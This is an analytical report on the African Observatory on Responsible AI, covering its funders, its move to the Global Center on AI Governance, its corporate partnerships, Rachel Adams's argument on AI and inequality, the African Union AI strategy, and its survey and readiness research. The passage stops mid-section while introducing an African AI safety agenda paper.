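# The African Observatory on Responsible AI

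## Origins, hosts and funders of the Observatory

The African Observatory on Responsible AI (the Observatory) is a pan-African initiative based in Cape Town at the Global Center on AI Governance (the Center), a think tank. Its staff study artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects in Africa, teach short courses, and advise governments and the African Union on AI policy. The Center defines responsible AI as AI that is designed, developed, deployed and governed so that it respects and protects human rights. This definition comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI (the Index), a country-by-country assessment of AI governance that the Center runs as a separate project.

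Aid agencies fund the Observatory, which is part of Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), a programme that funds AI research, policy work and innovation. AI4D began in Africa and now also covers Asia. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a state-owned Crown corporation, has co-funded AI4D throughout. The Global Health Network gives IDRC's founding year as 1970. IDRC's current partner in AI4D is the United Kingdom's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), the ministry in charge of diplomacy and aid.

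### What it set out to do

AI4D's *African Observatory on Responsible AI*, a project page from the programme's first phase, sets out the original aims. AI4D planned to make the continent a leading voice in global debate on responsible AI and thought the following three years would be critical. The Observatory would deepen understanding of AI's effects in Africa, promote evidence-based laws and policies suited to local conditions, and train African researchers to influence policymaking. Its three research priorities were AI's impact on race, gender and ethnicity; its impact on democracy, particularly elections; and enabling legislation, meaning national and regional laws on public integrity and corporate accountability in the use of AI. IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research* adds that, on race and gender, the Observatory would study how stereotypes, profiling and social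 prejudice arise when people build and use AI systems in different African settings.

According to AI4D's page for the second phase, also titled *African Observatory on Responsible AI*, the Observatory is to focus on how AI could reduce or worsen inequality in Africa. The page does not list the three earlier priorities. Race, gender and ethnicity fit easily under inequality, but elections and corporate accountability fit less well. Because the page is short, the omission is weak evidence that the team abandoned those subjects. Still, the emphasis has changed, and it now matches the interests of Rachel Adams, the human rights scholar who leads the project and whose 2024 book deals with AI and global inequality.

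In its first phase, the Observatory aimed to strengthen researchers, who would then influence policy. In its second, it aims to strengthen policymakers themselves and to work with them directly at the national, regional and global levels.

### The founding date

The sources disagree about when the Observatory began. The project report published by the African Observatory on Responsible AI (2024) covers 2021 to 2023. Civic Tech Field Guide's *African AI Observatory*, a directory entry dating from August 2023 at the latest, says "Established in 2022" and appears to be the Observatory's own description of itself. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Launch of a New Center on Equitable AI Governance Led out of Africa* (2024), dated 16 May 2024, credits the Observatory with expertise built up "over the past three years", which suggests a start in spring 2021. The Global Center on AI Governance's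 *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that the Center "established" the Observatory, but the founders' account in the same report says they only set out to build the Center in early 2024.

IDRC and Sweden's aid agency, Sida, launched AI4D in December 2020. Over the next year IDRC put out nine calls for policy research partners, and it chose Research ICT Africa, a digital policy think tank in Cape Town, to run the Observatory. A 2021 start for the project would explain both the period the project report covers and the press release's reference to "three years".

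The Observatory appears to have launched publicly in 2022. The oldest item that Research ICT Africa filed under the Observatory's name, in its *African Observatory on Responsible AI*, is from 16 May 2022 and announces a network of African and Asian policymakers. The launch year is an inference, since IDRC's article gives no start date for the grant, but it is consistent with every document written before 2025.

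The annual report's claim that the Center "established" the Observatory is harder to defend, because the Center opened in 2024 and the Observatory has a project report covering 2021. The Center even lists that project report among its own outputs for the year. Read charitably, "we" refers to people rather than the institution, since Adams led the Observatory before she led the Center. *African Observatory on Responsible AI Releases Comprehensive Report on AI Governance* (Werner, 2024), an earlier post for an AI auditing firm, also merges the two histories by dating the Observatory's founding to 2022 "under" the Center, about two years before the Center existed.

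### From Research ICT Africa to the Center

AI4D's first project page names Research ICT Africa as the host and lists only one person, Alison Gillwald. IDRC's article names Adams as project leader. According to a profile by APRI, a think tank on African policy, she led the Observatory while also directing a second AI4D project, the Just AI Centre, and serving as principal investigator of the Index, all from Research ICT Africa.

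The Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), South Africa's public institute for social research, is a third institution with a claim to the Observatory, which it lists twice among its projects. *African Observatory on responsible AI* lists Adams as the leader, with two colleagues, and has IDRC's name in its title. *African Observatory on Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AORAI)* lists Carolina Roscigno and Paul Plantinga as leaders and does not include Adams. Neither entry is dated. The HSRC may have taken part while Adams worked there, with colleagues continuing its share after she left, or it may equally have been a partner for the whole first phase. The entries do show that more than one institution regarded the Observatory as its project.

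The Observatory moved to the Global Center on AI Governance in May 2024. The press release of 16 May presented the Center as the new home of both the Observatory and the Index, and an item in the Center's *Stay Informed. Stay Engaged* the next day is titled "A New Home for the African Observatory". Research ICT Africa still has AI4D funding for its own project, which it describes in *Africa Just AI* as an African-centred approach to AI governance.

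AI4D's website does not fully reflect the move. The second-phase project page still lists Research ICT Africa as the Observatory's organisation, while AI4D's *Rachel Adams* lists her at the Center and as joint leader of the second phase with Fola Adeleke, a law professor who co-founded the Center. The project page may be out of date, or it may reflect a grant application submitted before the move. Either way, the mismatch is a little odd because the Center manages AI4D's website.

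The Global Center on AI Governance describes the Observatory as one of the projects it houses, but the company behind the Center's website bears the Observatory's name. According to the Center's *Terms of use*, that company is the African Observatory on Responsible Artificial Intelligence NPC, trading as Global Center on AI Governance. An NPC is a non-profit company under South African law. If the founders registered the company as a new legal home for the Observatory, that might be what they meant when they wrote that they established it. This is a guess, because the terms don't give a registration date.

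The Center and the Observatory are hard to separate in practice. A funder that pays the Center pays the company that bears the Observatory's name. In the 2024 report, Adeleke was executive director of the Center, head of the Observatory and one of three board members. The other two were Adams, the chief executive, and the education scholar Crain Soudien, the only director who did not also run the organisation.

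### The aid money

AI4D's first phase was a four-year, CAD 20 million partnership between IDRC and Sida. IDRC wrote that its policy partners, including the Observatory's host, would receive between CAD 300,000 and CAD 1.2 million, but it did not break the range down by project.

No public figure has surfaced for the Observatory's own grant in either phase, although IDRC publishes totals for other projects, including the Index (IDRC's *Global Index on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*). AI4D's *Just AI Center* gives a total of CAD 1,247,800 for Adams's other project at Research ICT Africa, and IDRC's *MENA AI Observatory* gives CAD 1,199,000 over 36 months for a similar observatory for the Middle East and North Africa. Based on these two grants, a reasonable guess is that the Observatory's first grant was up to CAD 1.2 million, which would be at most 6% of the programme's first budget.

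The second phase is much bigger, with a budget of £63.6 million from April 2024 to March 2029, according to FCDO's first annual review of the phase, *AI for Development* (2025). FCDO contributes £53 million, or five-sixths. Sida is no longer a partner. On 15 July 2024, three months after the phase began, the Center announced that the Observatory had received a "major grant", which was very probably its share of this budget. In its report for the following year, the Center named IDRC and FCDO as the Observatory's funders.

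That money pays for coordination as well as research. IDRC had commissioned the consultancy Genesis Analytics to evaluate AI4D's first phase, and one lesson was that the programme should do more to connect the people it funds. FCDO lists four changes made in response, the first being a grant to the Observatory to work with Niyel, a West African agency, on coordinating AI4D's regional policy hubs. The programme also relies on the Observatory to share knowledge among its projects and keep the AI4D website up to date.

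IDRC also appointed the Center in 2024 to lead communications for the whole of AI4D, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Our Projects*. The Center handles the programme's internal and external communications, manages its digital platforms, and built its new website and another for the Funders Collaborative, a group of donors who coordinate their spending on AI for development. In 2025 it helped organise a meeting in Cape Town of more than 150 people from AI4D projects. It also produced a seven-part podcast in which five of the programme's lead researchers talked about their work.

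When AI4D's website describes the Observatory's achievements, the Center is writing about itself on behalf of its main funder, which affects how to read those descriptions. The arrangement would also make it awkward for the Center to publish a finding that AI4D was failing. It is not improper for a grantee to do its funder's publicity, and a team that already knows the projects may well do it better than an agency would.

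One of the programme's two intended outcomes is better AI policy, which FCDO measures by counting the African and Asian countries whose scores on the Index improve. FCDO expects the Observatory's policy work to help raise those scores, so the Center receives money to improve scores that it also calculates. The staff who score countries may be scrupulous, and IDRC does pay for outside scrutiny, such as Genesis Analytics' evaluation, but an outcome measure from another institution would be more convincing.

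### The courses, and the companies

The Observatory ran two pilot courses in 2024. Twenty people took AI Ethics and Policy in Africa, a 12-week course with the Ethics Lab at the University of Cape Town. Another 50 people from 20 African countries, including government policymakers and data protection commissioners, attended AI and Human Rights in Africa, a week of 17 seminars with the University of Pretoria. Both courses gave African women priority for scholarships. Counting some custom sessions for other groups, the Center put the total at over 100 people trained.

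These numbers are small for a continent, though teaching one data protection commissioner may matter more than teaching a hundred casual learners. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the Cape Town course ran twice in 2025, in a five-week version, with five scholarships for African women, and Pretoria held its second week in October. A third course, on the economics of AI in Africa, began in early 2026 with the University of the Witwatersrand.

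The Center also launched a free online course, Introduction to Responsible AI. It planned the first intake for 200 people but admitted over 1,000 after the course was oversubscribed. That figure counts registrations, and many people who register for free online courses never finish them, so it is better evidence of demand than of learning.

Technology companies have supported two of the university courses. Meta backed the development of the human rights course, and the economics course first ran as a "fully funded programme in partnership with Google". The Global Center on AI Governance is inconsistent about whose courses these are. In its 2024 report, it attributes the human rights course to the Observatory. In *Education*, it says the Observatory launched the economics course, but in its 2025/2026 report it says the Center developed that course. If the courses are the Observatory's, companies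 have supported its teaching, even though its stated funders are two public bodies.

The Center has taken on larger jobs for both companies:

| Company | Period | Work | How the Center lists the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2024 | A landscape study of AI in Africa, with three policy briefs; support for the human rights course | Partner and funder |
| Meta | 2025/2026 | A report on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye | Partner only |
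| Google | 2025/2026 | Model frameworks for AI regulation, a training toolkit for data protection authorities and a white paper on cloud policy; the first economics course | Partner only |

The subjects are close to the companies' own interests. Two of the three policy briefs for Meta dealt with open-source AI, at a time when Meta was releasing its Llama models for anyone to download. The link is clearer in the toolkit for Google, which is meant for data protection authorities, the officials who would investigate Google if it mishandled Africans' personal data. The Center's projects page describes a toolkit, evidently the same one, that will help these authorities regulate AI and resolve disputes, "especially with multinational companies", and do so "without adversarial approaches". The description does not mention Google. A regulator with few staff may do better by negotiating than by suing,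 but a multinational has an obvious reason to want regulators to think so, and officials who take the training ought to know who commissioned it.

The Center says it is independent. In the 2025/2026 report, Adams called it "rigorous, independent, globally connected", and the Center promises that The Algorithmic Review, the Observatory's online magazine, favours intellectual independence over promotional or paid content. The claim has some support. The Observatory's core money comes from public agencies, not from the firms it writes about. The Center also takes money from funders with quite different interests. Luminate, a philanthropic foundation, paid for a report on technology and justice in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, which argued that lawmakers should start from the lives of workers and communities. There is no evidence that Meta or Google changed a conclusion in anything the Center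 published.

The claim deserves fuller disclosure, however. The Center's funders for 2024 were IDRC, the Government of Canada, FCDO, the Gates Foundation, the Atlantic Council (an American think tank), Meta, the German development agency GIZ and the University of Cape Town. The launch release had also named the American aid agency USAID as a backer, but USAID is not on the 2024 list. A year later the Atlantic Council, Meta and the university had dropped off, and Luminate and South Africa's science ministry had joined. Google was not on the later list either, although the same report describes work that both Google and Meta had commissioned. Neither list gives amounts, so readers cannot tell what share of the Center's work the two companies pay for.

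## Rachel Adams's argument on AI and inequality, and the African Union strategy

Rachel Adams runs the Center and leads the Observatory's second phase with Fola Adeleke. She also sits on the committee that helps UNESCO put its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics into practice. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence made her its executive director and gave her a research chair in January 2026. Cambridge's announcement, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*, still describes her as the Center's chief executive, so she appears to hold both jobs. In UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism*, she argues that fair AI governance needs research led from Africa and the rest of the "majority world", meaning the poorer countries where most people live. Her Cambridge post fits slightly awkwardly with that argument,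 though it may also bring it a wider audience.

### The argument of *The New Empire of AI*

At first, Adams did not think AI mattered much for Africa. In *The New Empire of AI* (Polity, 2024), she recalls a meeting of social scientists, held after the 2016 World Economic Forum in Davos, at which AI seemed remote from food security, housing and violence against women. By the time she wrote the book, she thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and that the history of empire helped explain why.

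Adams begins with ownership. She writes that six companies guide AI research and its uses: Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Alibaba. They want profit, but politicians and executives present AI as a gift to all humanity. She thinks this story protects the companies from scrutiny, because anyone who has not yet benefited can be told to wait. Her list omits OpenAI, but Microsoft was backing that company, so her point about concentration still holds. The Center has since taken commissions from two of the six, Meta and Alphabet's subsidiary Google.

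Adams argues that Africa's role in this economy is to supply cheap inputs, including labour and minerals, and buy expensive products. In an earlier policy paper, *AI in Africa* (2022), she had already argued that the continent was central to the early stages of AI production while foreign companies dominated its AI market. In an interview with the podcast Conflict Tipping (2024), she discussed how people are harmed in AI production, from labelling training data to handling electronic waste. *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), the University of Cape Town's account of the book's launch, also mentions the critical and rare earth minerals in the hardware and the energy and water that data centres use. The account is friendly and not independent, since Adams is an honorary research associate of the university's EthicsLab, which co-hosted the launch.

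Adams draws on colonial history in her argument. Empires took raw materials and labour from their colonies and left them dependent. Colonial officials sorted people by race and ruled through those categories, and Adams sees similar control when institutions use algorithms to classify people. Empires also relied on partnerships between governments and private companies, much as states now rely on Big Tech. She grants that some of this is new, because a company can exercise power through data and computation without occupying territory. But she stresses that European colonialism deliberately made the world deeply unequal.

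Colonial history explains why African countries enter the AI economy with so little capital and infrastructure, but it is less useful for predicting what happens next. A country can be poor because of colonialism and still gain a great deal from a cheap new technology, and companies can pursue profit without wanting poor countries to stay poor. The claim that AI widens the gap between rich and poor countries therefore needs an economic argument.

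Adams sets out the economics most fully in the article *AI Is Bad News for the Global South* (2024). It starts from a 2017 forecast by the consulting firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. PwC expected 84% of the gain to go to China, North America and Europe, and only 8% to a group it called "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets". Adams also cites the consulting firm McKinsey, which expected generative AI to help agriculture, Africa's largest sector, least and high-tech industry, banking and retail most.

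She gives several reasons why African countries will struggle to adopt the technology:

- Only 25% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, and African women are an estimated 32% less likely than men to use mobile internet.
- Developers train models mostly on English, so the output is often inaccurate or useless elsewhere.
- Innovators in poorer countries need at least twice the effort to make AI work locally, often by retraining models on local data.

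Adams expects AI to cause outright losses in Africa, as well as slower growth than in richer regions if adoption is slow. Companies in rich countries sent work abroad because labour was cheap there, and she argues that they will bring it home when machines become cheaper still. In her view, people with less schooling will lose most, and many will end up in temporary or gig work.

These claims are not equally well supported. Rich countries will very likely capture most of the money from AI, at least at first. It is harder to tell from PwC's figures whether the gap will widen, because that requires comparing each region's share of the gain with its share of the world economy, which Adams does not do. If the block that includes Africa already produces 8% of world output, an 8% share of the gain would leave the gap unchanged.

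Her evidence for outright losses is weaker. Her main figure is a World Bank estimate that generative AI could fully automate up to 5% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean. That could mean millions of jobs, but the estimate does not cover Africa, and she gives no comparable figure for rich countries, where more people do the office work that language models are good at.

Her weakest evidence concerns South Africa. Cyril Ramaphosa, who attended the Davos meeting as deputy president, set up a commission on the new technologies after he became president in 2018. Adams notes in the book that the country's Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, has risen since then, and concludes that the technological revolution has so far failed in its promise. But setting up a commission does not show that the country adopted AI, and the pandemic could also have contributed to the rise in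 inequality.

Independent criticism of the book seems scarce. In a short reader's note titled *The New Empire of AI*, amorehead takes Adams to mean that rich countries may have an early advantage but the long-term outcome is still open. This fits Adams's last chapter, "The Way Out", which includes a section on what governments should do.

### Could cheap AI narrow the gap?

There is a serious case that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, rather than widen it as Adams argues. Training a leading model is expensive, but using one need not be. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying for the training. A village clinic with no doctor might gain more from a decent medical model than a Swiss hospital gains from an excellent one. If cases like that are common, AI will help poor countries catch up even if every important model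 is built elsewhere.

Kallot (2025), founder of the company Amini, thinks people in low- and middle-income countries can use AI as an equaliser, and expects the real AI revolution to unfold in Accra, São Paulo, Nairobi and Jakarta, not in Silicon Valley. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot are more cautious in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, but they include open-weight models among the tools poorer countries could use to build their own capacity.

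Adams accepts part of this. In The Conversation's *AI in Africa* (2025), she wrote that AI could drive breakthroughs in agriculture and expand access to healthcare and education "if it's steered correctly". She thought that without deliberate action it would deepen inequality more than it expanded opportunity. Her earlier article suggests she would say that a free open model is no use to someone without a connection or a smartphone, and that a developer who downloads one still has to make it work in local languages and conditions.

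The 2026 figures on access mostly support Adams's argument. Munga (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* that 36% of people in Africa use the internet. The continent has under 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5% of its AI specialists can get the computing power they need. Munga also writes that African countries still depend on models that exclude their languages. Munga puts access to electricity in sub-Saharan Africa at 53% of people, and open models do not address that shortage.

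But these figures measure who can use AI, not how much it benefits them. Even 36% of Africa's population is around half a billion people, and the price of a good model matters a lot to them. Connected Africans could plausibly gain a good deal while their neighbours gain almost nothing, widening inequality within African countries whatever happens between countries. Settling the argument would require measuring how much AI has raised output in rich and poor countries, but Adams relies on forecasts.

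Cheap access may also not last. Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's New AI Action Plan Spells Trouble for the Global South* warns that developing countries could miss out on American cooperation and lose access to affordable Chinese technology. The risk is greater for chips, cloud services and later versions of models than for open models that people have already downloaded, which no government can recall. The warning still supports Adams's view that dependence is a drawback even when the product is cheap.

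### The Continental AI Strategy

In 2024 the African Union Commission (the Union's secretariat) and UNESCO appointed Adams "a lead consultant" to draft a Continental AI Strategy, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Global Centre on AI Governance Experts Engaged in Key AI Policy Processes* (2024). Ayantola Alayande, a researcher in her office, supported the work.

Public consultations on the draft in April 2024 covered four areas: using AI for social, economic and cultural development; reducing its risks and governing it ethically; building African capabilities; and cooperating within Africa and beyond. The African Union's Executive Council, a body of government ministers, endorsed the strategy at its meeting in Accra on 18 and 19 July. Three months is quick for a document that covers 55 countries, but it left the public little time to change much.

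The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has five focus areas. Four closely match the consultation topics, and the fifth is public and private investment. Under these, the African Union lists fifteen areas for action, including regulation, technical standards, ethical principles, start-ups, datasets, computing power, and skills in schools and workplaces. It wants governments to adopt AI in public services and in sectors such as agriculture, health and education.

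Under the strategy, member states should also write national AI strategies, make AI a national priority and develop rules for advanced systems. The Commission should carry out African-led research on AI's risks, hold an annual conference on AI safety and security, and set up an expert group on peace and security. It should also write a five-year implementation plan that allows for the large differences between countries. These are requests, and the African Union has no obvious way to make a government comply.

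By July 2026, two years after Accra, the results were modest. According to Munga, African governments were developing national policies that reflected the continent's shared priorities, and some were beginning to see a need for binding law. Funding was a bigger problem. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, a separate statement that built on the strategy, had set out a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which had yet to take off. The African Development Bank puts the continent's annual shortfall in funding for all infrastructure at $68 billion to $100 billion, which is more than the entire fund.

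The strategy may also lack political attention. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center observes that technology ministries handle AI policy in most African countries, whereas presidents and prime ministers take charge of it in the Gulf states. Two years is early for a strategy that depends on power stations and data centres, so slow progress does not prove it has failed.

### How much of the strategy came from Adams?

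Descriptions of Adams's role vary. The Center called her "a lead consultant" in May 2024. AI4D calls her "a lead drafter", and a biography published by Globethics, an ethics organisation she advises, credits her with having "co-led the drafting". These descriptions could all be true, but the credit given to her has tended to grow.

In its own acknowledgements, the African Union credits Amani Abou-Zeid, then the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, with leading the work, and Souhila Amazouz, a digital policy officer, with coordinating the technical team. It then thanks more than 40 contributors from African Union bodies, regional blocs, the African Development Bank, UNESCO and elsewhere. Adams comes last, after Lishan Adam and Linda Bonyo. None of the three has an institution beside their name, so Adam and Bonyo may also have been consultants. The acknowledgements do not mention the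 Observatory or the Center.

The African Union Development Agency (AUDA-NEPAD) had already produced a white paper with a panel of ten experts, its secretariat and a larger group of AI researchers, including Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Chinasa T. Okolo of Cornell University. Adams was not among them. The paper, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024), is dated both June 2023 and April 2024 and is described in parts of its text as a continental strategy. It proposes an African AI research institute and an African Union AI fund of $100 million over five years, with 70% for start-ups and 30% for research. Investment was not one of the four consultation topics, so its inclusion in the final strategy may be partly due to the white paper, though nothing on record confirms this.

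The strategy partly matches Adams's published work, most closely on infrastructure. In 2022 Adams recommended that African governments prioritize skills and digital, data and computing infrastructure, and the African Union asks for all of these. But AUDA-NEPAD had asked for them too, and almost any African AI strategy would probably include them.

The phrase "AI divide" is another match. The African Union warns of a divide "between and within countries", and Adams titled the introduction to her book "The AI Divide". This looks more like her influence, since inequality between countries is her main subject. But the phrase is also a natural extension of "digital divide", which development agencies have used for decades.

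Adams and the African Union strategy both cite PwC's $15.7 trillion forecast, but Adams emphasises how little of that sum would reach Africa. The strategy's introduction presents the forecast as evidence of AI's "impressive" effect on the world economy, in a passage that gives only the total. The foreword is even more hopeful and refers to a "cultural renaissance". Neither the foreword nor the executive summary mentions colonial history or the power of the large technology companies. At her book launch, according to the University of Cape Town, Adams urged people to be sceptical of AI as "the one technology that can do it all". If Adams drafted these passages of the strategy, she did so as a consultant writing for a client.

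A drafting credit is fairly weak evidence of influence, because the person who writes a sentence may be recording what the client had already decided, and the client can cut whatever it dislikes. Much stronger evidence would be an early draft without some commitment, a written proposal from Adams or the Observatory to add it, and a later draft that includes it. No such record is public. The strategy's human rights language could easily have come from UNESCO, which jointly appointed Adams and gave the African Union technical support. The strategy also describes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics at some length.

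The strategy may also have influenced Adams. In 2025 she called for an African AI safety institute, compulsory safety and ethics audits for high-risk systems, and a larger African role in setting global standards, according to Stuff's *AI in Africa* (2025). The African Union had already asked for a yearly safety conference and more African participation in global AI governance. Adams may have been developing ideas she had put into the strategy herself, or ideas she encountered while working on it.

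The Observatory's funders take a more generous view. In its April 2025 review, FCDO reported that AI4D grantees had contributed to drafting the continental strategy and six national ones, and treated this as a sign that good research had raised their standing with policymakers. The same paragraph also describes the grantees as "consulted", a weaker claim. FCDO's AI4D money supports both AUDA-NEPAD and the Observatory, so the programme could take some credit whichever had more effect.

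Adams probably helped shape the text, and the African Union probably valued her expertise. It is unknown how much the strategy would have differed without her. The case that the Observatory influenced it as an institution is weaker still, because she was appointed as an individual.

### National strategies and the policymaker network

The Center's staff have also advised national governments. South Africa's National Advisory Council on Innovation appointed Adams, Adeleke and Mark Gaffley to a working group on a national AI strategy. The group first met in April 2024. Nigeria's government invited Adeleke to a four-day workshop to draft its AI strategy, including the investments and governance structures the strategy would need.

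Nigeria and South Africa are both on FCDO's list of strategies that AI4D grantees helped to draft, but the review does not record whether either government adopted the result or which passages came from the Center's staff. Munga describes Nigeria as one of the first African countries to move beyond strategy towards an AI law, intended to make AI safe and ethical while promoting growth. It would take much more evidence to link that law to one participant in a four-day workshop. South Africa's working group gave the Center a better chance to influence policy, because it included three people from the Center and the process was longer, but the Center's public record of it ends with the first meeting.

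The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network is a slower way of reaching governments. Research ICT Africa announced its launch in May 2022, in a notice tagged with Ghana, India, Kenya, South Africa and Uganda. The network now also includes policymakers from Rwanda and Indonesia, along with the HSRC and the German development agency GIZ. The Center became its secretariat in 2025 and planned to continue in that role in 2026.

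Members took part in sessions at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026 and held a closed-door meeting on infrastructure, governance, regulation and safety, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. The Center then published a discussion document on cooperation between the countries. Officials from the seven governments face similar problems and may well speak more frankly in private, so the network could be useful even if it never produces a joint policy. But because the meeting was closed, outsiders cannot tell whether it led any member to change its rules.

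## Research on public attitudes, national readiness and AI risks in Africa

Much of the Observatory's research is public, so it is easier to judge than the Observatory's influence on governments. The Observatory claims credit for a national opinion survey, nine country studies for UNESCO, a collection of journal articles and a submission to the United Nations. The Center claims credit for a paper on AI safety, although some of the same people worked on it.

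### What South Africans know about AI

*Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) found that most South Africans know little or nothing about AI. It used a module of AI questions added to the South African Social Attitudes Survey, which the HSRC has run every year since 2003. The Center designed and led the module with the HSRC, under the Observatory's name.

Fieldworkers interviewed 3,095 people aged 16 and over across all nine provinces, in rural and urban areas. People answered in the official language they preferred. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error just under two percentage points, but household surveys usually have a somewhat wider one.

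*One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (The Conversation, 2025) gives the main results: 37% of people had never heard of AI, and another 36% had heard of it but knew very little. Together that is 73%, which the Global Center on AI Governance rounds down to "around two-thirds" in its annual report. Most people's information came from social media. Only 4% had learned about AI through formal education and 2% through work or professional training.

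Nearly 47% thought AI's effect on society was largely positive, while 40% had no clear leaning. These opinions probably aren't very firm, because only 27% of people knew more than "very little" about AI. If everyone answered the question, at least 20 of those 47 percentage points came from people who knew very little or nothing about it.

Respondents trusted the government's use of AI most in health and education, but they also wanted limits there. They objected to AI caring for people unsupervised and wanted to preserve learning based on human experience. They also worried about scams and about machines replacing them at work.

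The Center says the study paid particular attention to gender, but neither its annual report nor the researchers' article gives separate figures for women and men. A gap in awareness between them would help support Adams's argument about inequality, which relies partly on African women having less access to the internet.

Surveys by the polling company Ipsos for Google produced very different results. Creamer Media's *South African online population expresses optimism about AI* reports that 55% of South Africans had used generative AI in the past year, up from 45% in 2023. According to iAfrica, a later survey found that 70% of adults had used a chatbot. The first survey covered only people who were already online. The second probably did too, because its reported 25-point rise since 2023 implies the same starting figure of 45%. Some people may also use a chatbot without knowing the term "AI".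 The Observatory's sample is much more useful to a government planning services for everyone.

It is a poor guide to the rest of Africa, however. South Africa is richer than most African countries, so awareness could well be lower elsewhere, but it could be higher in a country such as Kenya, where many people do digital work for foreign companies. AllAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026) describes a survey of young people in ten African and South Asian countries, who seemed more optimistic about AI than their Western peers. That survey covers more countries, but its sample of young adults doesn't represent whole populations.

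Attitudes toward AI may depend less on country than one might expect. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) compared attitudes in 29 countries and found that differences between countries explained only 5% to 7% of the variation. But they looked at job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery, not at whether people knew what AI was. Awareness depends heavily on schooling and internet access, which differ a lot between African countries. The Center hopes to repeat its survey elsewhere on the continent, which would show whether awareness differs between countries too.

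### How a UNESCO readiness assessment works

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics asks governments to assess how prepared they are to govern AI. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, UNESCO appointed the Observatory's team to lead these readiness assessments in nine countries: Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa and Zimbabwe. In mid-2024, UNESCO was carrying out assessments in 22 African countries.

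An assessment goes roughly as follows:

1. UNESCO and the government agree to carry one out and bring in researchers. For Chile's assessment, UNESCO worked with the government and a consultancy for a year.
2. The researchers gather evidence on five subjects, which TechAfrica News' *Namibia Unveils Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) lists as legal, technical, social, educational and economic. The Observatory's team consults ministries, policymakers and local experts.
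3. They write a draft that describes how ready the country is, identifies gaps in its institutions and recommends what to do about them.
4. Officials and outsiders review the draft. ITWeb Africa's *Malawi moves to strengthen AI ecosystem* describes a workshop in Lilongwe where government officials, academics and development partners went through the findings.
5. UNESCO and the government release the final report, and the government decides what to do with it.

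The government therefore helps review an assessment of itself. This can correct mistakes and make officials more willing to act, but it also lets them soften criticism. An assessment is best read as an informed diagnosis that the government was willing to accept.

The Observatory's share of the work on each report is also unclear. TechAfrica News credits Namibia's report to the country's National Commission on Research, Science and Technology, working with UNESCO and with support from Japan. The Observatory may have led the research while the commission took formal responsibility, but "led" could mean anything from writing most of a report to coordinating the people who did.

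### What Kenya did with its assessment

By the time of the Center's first annual report, the team had finished four assessments, and those for Kenya and South Africa were public. UNESCO's regional office presented the Kenyan assessment at a forum in June 2024. The assessment was the first in Eastern Africa to reach this stage, according to a release reposted by Publicnow (2024).

*Kenya hosts the Eastern Africa Sub-Regional Forum for Artificial Intelligence*, by Kenya's delegation to UNESCO, gives some of the assessment's contents. The assessors noted that Kenya ranked 24th in the world for exports of information and communication services, and that these exports grew by more than 11% in 2023. A key recommendation was to write a national AI strategy. allAfrica reported that Kenya's ambassador to UNESCO used the forum to call for more spending on infrastructure, technology hubs and business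 incubators. He may not have taken these ideas from the assessment.

Kenya launched a strategy for 2025 to 2030 nine months later, in March 2025. The assessment probably didn't cause the government to write one, because the delegation had already written in 2024 that work on a strategy "has started". It may have influenced the contents, because the Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) has a section called "Kenya's AI Readiness Assessment", though this could refer to UNESCO's study or to the government's own.

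The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) argues that a lack of responsive regulation is holding back the use of AI in Kenya. The government has made more progress on training. In November 2025, UNESCO and Oxford University launched an online course on AI in government, which senior Kenyan officials took through the Kenya School of Government, according to the Joint SDG Fund's *Kenya Accelerates Governance-Led AI Transformation* (2026).

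In 2026 South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy that contained fictitious sources, according to Bizcommunity's *Capturing SA's AI moment*. Malisa-van der Walt (2026) argues in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* that the revised draft has to win back public trust.

Assessors of Namibia's readiness for AI found many people keen to develop it, but weak infrastructure and policy. As van der Walt reports in *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*, they recommended AI-specific regulation and a national institute for responsible AI, and wanted policymakers to gain more expertise.

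*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scores 20 African countries on a twelve-point scale. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had added a budget, laws or a way to monitor progress. Even a finished strategy is therefore a modest result. If the Observatory wants to show that its assessments work, the number of funded commitments would be better evidence than the number of strategies.

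### The African agenda for AI safety

In August 2025 the Center published *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the dangers of AI in Africa and what to do about them. The paper has 25 authors, of whom seven worked at the Center and one worked for IDRC, which funds the Observatory.

The paper defines AI safety to include unemployment, pollution and dependence on foreign companies, as well as the accidents and misuse that researchers elsewhere also cover. It borrows three categories of risk from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review published in January 2025: malicious use, malfunction, and systemic risks, which come from AI's wider effects on society.

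Their examples are a mixture of things that have happened and things they expect or fear:

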